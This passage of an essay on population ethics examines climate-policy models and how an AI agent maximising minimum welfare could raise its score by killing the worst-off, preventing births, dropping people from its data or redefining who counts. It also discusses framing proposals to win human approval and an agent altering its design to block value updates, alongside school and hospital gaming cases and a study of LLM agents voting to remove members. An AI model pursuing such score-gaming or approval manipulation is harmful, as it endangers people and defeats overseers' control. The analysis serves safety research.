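Under total utilitarianism with an η of 2, and ignoring all other damage from climate change, continuing past trends ranks above the 3°C policy only if warming adds nothing to the risk of extinction. An added risk of one in ten million per degree is enough to reverse the ranking. When the model includes the other damage, the 3°C policy ranks higher at every level of risk.

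How much a planner values a larger population matters most when the risk is small. With an η of 1.5 and damage included, total utilitarianism favours the 2°C policy at an added risk of one in ten million per degree, while average utilitarianism favours the 3°C policy until the added risk reaches about one in a hundred thousand. The risk figures are guesses, since nobody has data on human extinction. The summary of the published version, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020), reports that low inequality aversion and a preference for large populations generally favour the most ambitious policy, but the effect of inequality aversion is sometimes reversed.

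*When opposites attract*, a later study by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, is mainly about this reversal. In an early draft from 2019, they compare 250 carbon budgets, or limits on total emissions, ranging from 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, low enough to keep warming to about 1.5°C, to 5,800 billion, which would take it above 6°C. They vary inequality aversion from 1 to 4.5.

If warming doesn't affect the risk of extinction, strong aversion to inequality favours large budgets. Future people will be richer, so a planner who cares most about the poor spares the present generation. If each degree of warming adds a one in ten million risk of extinction, the best budget with an η of 2.5 and a β of 0.5 falls from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes. With an η of 3, the best budget is 5,000 billion tonnes under average utilitarianism but less than 1,600 billion under total utilitarianism. As long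 as β is above zero, tight budgets are best both when η is close to 1 and when it is above 3. At an added risk between one in a thousand and one in a hundred per degree, the tightest budget is best for every combination of values. At one in ten, a looser budget is better again, since later generations are unlikely to exist whatever we do.

Planners with low and high inequality aversion (η) can both favor cutting emissions, the former mainly to protect the consumption of future people and the latter mainly so that those people will exist. Suppose the neutral level of consumption is 1, and cutting emissions lowers a living person's consumption from 10 to 9. If this prevents a loss of 1 to a future person who consumes 100, the benefit is about a tenth as large as the living person's loss when η is 1, and about one twelve-thousandth as large when η is 4. Ordinary climate damage therefore gives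 a strongly egalitarian planner little reason to act. But if cutting emissions allows one more person to exist at 10, total utilitarianism treats that as worth the same sacrifice by about 22 people when η is 1, and by about 2,700 when η is 4.

In *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023) model the catastrophe as a sharp fall in population and consumption rather than extinction. This gives egalitarians a more direct reason to prevent it, because the survivors would be poor. Méjean and colleagues explain that the opposing views agree because higher inequality aversion gives less weight to ordinary damage but more to the catastrophe. They also find that the value placed on a larger population makes almost no difference when inequality aversion is very low or very high.

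Leximin does not necessarily also support strict climate policy. In the 2017 model, consumption rises over time under all three policies, so the present generation is the worst off. Suppose there is no uncertainty, and one living person would consume 10 if humanity ends with them, or 9.9 if they pay to secure one successor who consumes 20. Naive leximin favours extinction, because 10 is higher than 9.9. Critical-level leximin with the critical level at neutral treats the missing successor as if they consumed 1, the neutral level. It therefore compares (1, 10) with (9.9, 20) and favours paying. It would still favour paying if that left the living person with only 1.1.

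## What an artificial agent maximising minimum welfare would do

The planners in the previous section could choose only the number of children and how to share resources. An artificial agent might also be able to affect who stays alive and who appears in its data. If its objective is to maximise the minimum welfare of the people it counts, it can raise that minimum by making the worst-off person better off or by removing that person from the count. The objective doesn't distinguish between these methods, so the agent chooses whichever leads to the higher minimum.

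As in earlier examples, removing the worst-off person often results in a higher minimum welfare than helping them, especially if helping them lowers other people's welfare and makes one of those people the new minimum.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this problem for a hypothetical agent that predicts possible futures and estimates how each person would rate them on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, based on Rawls, the agent maximises the lowest rating. Hibbard asks how it should treat someone it expects to die. If it leaves that person out of the minimum, it may cause the deaths of people who would give low ratings. If it counts that person's rating as 0, and nothing can prevent the death, the lowest rating is 0 whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to help anyone else.

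In the earlier case of the worst life in history, leximin would still give the agent a reason to help others, but it doesn't remove the incentive to kill if the dead are no longer counted. Partly for these reasons, Hibbard prefers an average in which the dead count as 0 and raising a low rating matters more than raising a high one by the same amount.

### Ways of shrinking the counted set

An agent could make the worst-off person disappear from the count in at least four ways:

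- Death. The agent kills someone, or withholds help that would have kept them alive.
- Prevented birth. It sterilises people, persuades them not to have children, or makes raising children too expensive.
- Exclusion from the data. It stops measuring how some people are doing, or treats them so badly that they leave the service that collects the data.
- Redefinition. It changes the rule for who counts, for example by moving people into a category that the score doesn't cover.

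Changing the data or the definition can be much easier than changing who exists, and the people left out may be no better off than before. A lifetime count doesn't prevent this, because it also relies on accurate records.

An agent may be able to influence the definition of who counts even when it doesn't write it. Hibbard suggests that the people already on the agent's list could decide by consensus who else counts as human, which would allow the list to include new kinds of beings. An agent that could sway that consensus could keep beings with bad lives off the list.

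### One decision under several rankings

Suppose A, B and C have lifetime welfare of 2, 8 and 9. An agent can help A, which raises her welfare to 5 but lowers B's and C's by 1 each. It can instead kill her, which lowers her lifetime welfare to 1, or do neither. It also decides whether two children, D and E, will both be born or neither will. D would have a lifetime welfare of −1 and E would have 9.

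This gives the agent six options. For the snapshot count, the same figures in the table also serve as current levels, and the snapshot comes after any killing or births.

| Option | Snapshot count | Lifetime count |
|---|---|---|
| Help A, prevent the births | (5, 7, 8) | (5, 7, 8) |
| Help A, allow the births | (−1, 5, 7, 8, 9) | (−1, 5, 7, 8, 9) |
| Do neither, prevent the births | (2, 8, 9) | (2, 8, 9) |
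| Do neither, allow the births | (−1, 2, 8, 9, 9) | (−1, 2, 8, 9, 9) |
| Kill A, prevent the births | (8, 9) | (1, 8, 9) |
| Kill A, allow the births | (−1, 8, 9, 9) | (−1, 1, 8, 9, 9) |

With a snapshot count, naive leximin ranks (8, 9) first, so the agent kills A and prevents the births. Helping A would not change this, however much she gained, because it brings B down to 7 and the minimum could then be at most 7. If the agent later faces a similar choice, it has the same reason to kill B, who is now the worst-off person.

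If the agent counts the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, killing A would leave her in the count with a welfare of 1, so the agent helps her instead. It still prevents the births, because D would lower the minimum from 5 to −1.

Critical-level leximin with c at 0 leads to the same choice. The rule adds two imaginary people at 0 to the outcome in which the agent helps A and prevents the births, then compares (0, 0, 5, 7, 8) with (−1, 5, 7, 8, 9). D's −1 decides the comparison, and E's good life doesn't count, as with the larger groups in the section on critical levels. If the agent could choose about each child separately, it would prevent D's birth and allow E's.

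Under both the shared-people and necessitarian versions of person-affecting leximin, the agent helps A and is indifferent to the births. A, B and C exist in all six outcomes, and A has 5 if the agent helps her, 1 if it kills her and 2 if it does neither. Under the complaint rule, the agent also helps A, but it avoids the births because D would have a complaint.

Suppose that D would have 1 instead of −1, so that both children would have lives worth living. If c is 0, the agent allows the births, because (1, 5, 7, 8, 9) ranks above (0, 0, 5, 7, 8). If c is 5, the agent prevents the births, because (5, 5, 5, 7, 8) ranks above (1, 5, 7, 8, 9). The table below uses lifetime counts except in the first row.

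| Ranking | Choice about A | Births if D has −1 | Births if D has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive leximin, snapshot count | kills her | prevents | prevents |
| Naive leximin, lifetime count | helps her | prevents | prevents |
| Critical-level leximin, c = 0 | helps her | prevents | allows |
| Critical-level leximin, c = 5 | helps her | prevents | prevents |
| Person-affecting leximin | helps her | indifferent | indifferent |

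A total utilitarian agent would help A and allow the births even if D had −1, because E's 9 outweighs that. Total lifetime welfare would be 28 with the births and 20 without them.

As before, a critical level can't replace a lifetime count. With a snapshot count and c at 0, the agent still helps A, because she would count as 0 if it killed her. But with c at 5, it kills her. The rule then compares (5, 5, 5, 8, 9) if she is dead with (5, 5, 5, 7, 8) if she gets help. A's absence counts as 5, the same welfare that help would give her, and killing her saves B and C from losing 1 each.

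In practice, an agent would be unsure how D's life would go. This makes births look even worse to an agent that uses maximin without adjusting for population size, because an extra person can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that D will have −1 and a 99 per cent chance that D will have 50. The expected minimum is 5 without the births and 4.94 with them, so an agent that maximises the expected minimum prevents them. It would still prevent them if the chance of a good life were 99.9 per cent.

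### Hospitals and schools that chose whom to count

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system removing people to raise a minimum. But hospitals and schools have long worked under published scores, and some could influence which patients or pupils those scores covered.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of hospitals' and surgeons' heart bypass patients. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only for what their data recorded. A surgeon who knew that a patient was sicker than the data showed could improve their published rate by turning that patient away. In one survey, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said that because of these report cards they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

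Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in the two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness by how much hospital care each patient had needed in the year before admission. By this measure, illness severity among bypass patients fell by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. There was no such fall among heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can't select in the same way because most arrive as emergencies. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose, but only among the healthier ones.

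The sicker patients did worse. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate rose significantly under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but not under another. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the policy made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

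The score in this case was an average, so the case doesn't directly test the incentive that a minimum creates. A minimum would reward turning away the riskiest patient much more. Suppose a surgeon has 99 patients with a 98 per cent chance of survival and one with a 60 per cent chance. Leaving risk adjustment aside, refusing the last patient raises the average from 97.62 to 98 per cent, but it raises the minimum from 60 to 98 per cent. But once the surgeon has accepted that patient, refusing any of the others would not raise the minimum.

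American school rules came closer to using a minimum. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a school made "adequate yearly progress" only if every sufficiently large subgroup of its pupils, such as those with limited English, met the state's targets. The school's result therefore depended on the subgroup that did worst relative to its target, but each subgroup's result depended on the share of its pupils who passed. Suppose the target is 60 per cent and 28 of a subgroup's 50 pupils (56 per cent) would pass. If four pupils who would fail don't take the test, the share rises to almost 61 per cent, and the whole school may pass.

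In El Paso, Texas, administrators removed pupils from the count on a large scale. The federal rating depended on tests taken in the 10th grade. Education Week (2013) reports that at least two schools promoted pupils straight from the 9th grade to the 11th so that they never took the test, and that the district encouraged others to drop out. According to The Texas Tribune (2012), administrators allegedly sent truant officers to tell some pupils to stay away on test days, and added or deleted credits so that others would officially be in the 9th or 11th grade.

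The scheme kept hundreds of sophomores from taking the tests and brought the superintendent, Lorenzo Garcia, at least $56,000 in bonuses, according to CBS News' *Ex-Texas school chief gets 3.5 years for test fraud*. One high school had 381 freshmen in 2007 and only 170 sophomores the following autumn, according to EdSurge, although some pupils leave or repeat a year at any school. Education Week's *Assessment News in Brief* (2016) reports that five educators were later charged over the alleged scheme, which included preventing pupils with limited English from taking the test. Several of the five maintained their innocence.

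Removing low-performing pupils would also have raised an overall average, so we can't tell from this case how much of the incentive came from the every-subgroup rule. But it does show that people held accountable for a score will sometimes change who is counted, even when this harms the people the rule was meant to help.

### Machine learning that focuses on the worst-off group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) found in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that training a machine learning system to focus on the worst-off group can keep its members from leaving. They studied systems such as speech recognisers, which developers usually train to minimise the average error over all users. A minority with an unusual accent has little effect on the average, so the system makes more errors for its members, and some of them stop using it. Developers then retrain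 the system on the remaining users, and it serves the minority even worse. In a simulation of this process, two groups began with equal size and similar accuracy, but one had almost vanished after 500 rounds.

The researchers compared this with training that minimises the worst average error over all mixtures of users close to the observed one. The alternative limits the error for any group above a chosen minimum size, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. In the simulation, it prevented the collapse in accuracy for the minority group.

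They also tested both methods on a text autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard American English. About a thousand people tried versions of it and answered a survey, and the researchers used the answers to simulate how user numbers would change. For the African-American English group, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 per cent. These are projections from what people said they would do, not observations of users leaving.

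Worst-case training helps here because it treats the current users as fixed. A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows what could happen if an agent planned ahead. Half the users want a system to answer −1 and half want it to answer 1, and each user's error is the distance between the answer and what they want. An answer of 0 gives everyone an error of 1. If the second group left, the system could answer −1 and the remaining users would have no error.

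A system that minimises the worst error among its current users answers 0. But an agent scored on the worst error among the users who remain at the end would do better to answer −1 from the start, which gives the second group an error of 2 and may drive it away. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this incentive with a goal that resembles a lifetime count. They aim to limit the worst error for any group in any round, so the early error of 2 still counts after the group has left.

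Most later research still treats the set of people as given. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models how groups grow or shrink when a system has to satisfy various fairness criteria, but the system chooses what is best for only one time step. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes proposals for an agent that improves the worst experience any user has and for training methods that minimise the largest loss across groups. The methods in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) find the best option under leximin among lists of the same length. An algorithm that works only with such lists cannot gain by removing someone, because no option has a shorter list.

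*Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) discusses using leximin to compare systems by how well they serve their worst-served users. If the evaluation misses users who have already left, a system that has lost its worst-served users can look better than one that has kept them.

Developers can also apply a max-min objective to language models. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A variant, MaxMin-RLHF, estimates each group's preferences separately, then trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it satisfies least. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that this variant serves a minority worse as the minority's share of the data falls, and proposes learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data. The people who collect the training data decide which groups it covers, so a group can lose protection without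 the model doing anything to remove it.

### AI agents that voted to remove one another

In the closest case to deliberate removal, AI agents remove other AI agents. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five language-model agents share a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that runs short and has no savings drops out permanently. The agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, and enact them by majority vote. A law can limit catches, move resources between agents or remove a member.

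In the harshest setting, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. Rehm's main measure counts a run as a success if the community lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. This is similar to a minimum with a snapshot count, because one starving member is enough for failure, but members whom the others vote out don't count as having starved.

With ordinary voting, only one of 40 runs in this setting succeeded. When the agents used extended reasoning, 11 of 40 succeeded, and all 11 communities had removed members. Rehm also gave the community a starting treasury of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by passing laws. Again 11 of 40 runs succeeded, but in ten of them all five members survived to the end.

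When the treasury in this experiment could cover the shortfall, the agents almost stopped proposing removals, which suggests that the choice between helping and removing members depends heavily on what help is available. Without savings, the community had to reduce its numbers or let someone starve. However, none of the agents was maximising minimum welfare, and the results don't show that any of them removed members to exploit the measure.

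### Keeping a fixed list of people

Designers could keep the ranking and restrict the agent instead, for example by giving it a list of everyone alive when it makes its decision and keeping these people on the list whatever happens to them. Hibbard uses such a list, mainly to stop the agent from creating new people who are easier to satisfy. This protection also matters under critical-level leximin, because adding people can improve an outcome under that ranking, even though it can't raise an ordinary minimum.

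If the agent considers only a fixed list of A, B and C, and counts each person's welfare over a whole life, it helps A. It has no reason to prevent the births of D and E, because they are not on the list. But like necessitarian leximin, it would allow the births even if D's welfare were −1,000, and would ensure that they happened if C gained anything. It would also ignore the welfare of anyone the designers left off the list by mistake.

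Designers would eventually have to update the list, or the agent would end up serving only people who were alive when it started. But updating can bring back the incentive to prevent births. Suppose D would have welfare 1 at birth and then join the list, and the agent would then lower A from 5 to 3 to raise D to 2. An agent that foresees this but still uses the current list compares (5, 7, 8) without the births to (3, 7, 8) with them, and prevents them to protect A. Hibbard raises a related worry that an agent may try to change its own design to prevent updates to the human values it works with.

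### Banning killing

A simple rule that the agent must never kill anyone can be added to any ranking. In the example, a naive leximin agent with a snapshot count would then help A, because (5, 7, 8) is the best remaining outcome. But it would still prevent the births. And if A were ill and would die without help, the agent would let her die, since her death would raise the minimum from 5 to 8 without breaking the rule.

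D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, examines what an AI system might do if it followed moral rules against causing harm and concluded that people should not have children. His examples also apply to an agent that opposes births because they would lower minimum welfare. It might sterilise people without killing them, persuade them not to have children, or buy up resources and refuse to sell them at prices families can afford. Designers could ban each of these actions too, but they would have to think of them in advance, and some, such as persuasion, are hard to separate from things we want an agent to do.

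The wording of the ban also matters, because an agent that understands it as a goal of killing as few people as possible over time might kill someone now to prevent itself from killing more people later. D'Alessandro notes that several philosophers have defended this reading of such duties.

Risk is a further difficulty, because almost every action has some chance of contributing to a death, and an agent that had to avoid all such chances could do nothing. The agent could instead be allowed to take actions whose risk is below some threshold. As D’Alessandro points out, any threshold is arbitrary, and it does not help the agent choose when every option is above it, even if one would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone. A threshold for single actions also does not limit the total risk. If the agent takes a thousand independent actions, each with a one in a thousand chance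 of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent.

### Requiring human approval

Designers could also let the agent help people freely but require human approval for anything that changes who lives or how many people are born. This would have prevented it from killing A or stopping the births on its own initiative. The rule is hard to define because ordinary policies on housing, education or health care also affect how many children people have. If all of these needed approval, the agent could do little without it. But if the rule covered only deliberate changes to the population, the agent could favour housing policies that make large families unaffordable and claim they had another purpose.

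Approval also depends on how the agent presents its proposals. Rehm showed language models different forms of a removal law from one of the runs. 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour when the preview named a member who would be removed at once, compared with 54.7 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later round and the preview named nobody. About two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most understood what they were approving. Adding a sentence that named the future victim reduced support to 32.6 per cent.

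People might vote differently from language models, but they too would probably find it easier to approve a policy that harms nobody they can identify. Incentives for smaller families are such a policy because the people whose births they prevent never exist, whereas killing A has an identifiable victim.

An agent might be able to persuade humanity to stop having children without misleading anyone. D'Alessandro argues that it might have to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or pressure everyone else. He thinks extinction would still be a catastrophe if people agreed to it under such influence, just as a suicide under social pressure can be a tragedy even if it is in some sense voluntary.

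The people who give approval also have their own interests. In Zuber's two-generation model, people consume less if they have children. If they value only their own consumption, they would need no persuasion to approve a proposal to have no next generation, and the people who would have belonged to that generation could not vote against it.
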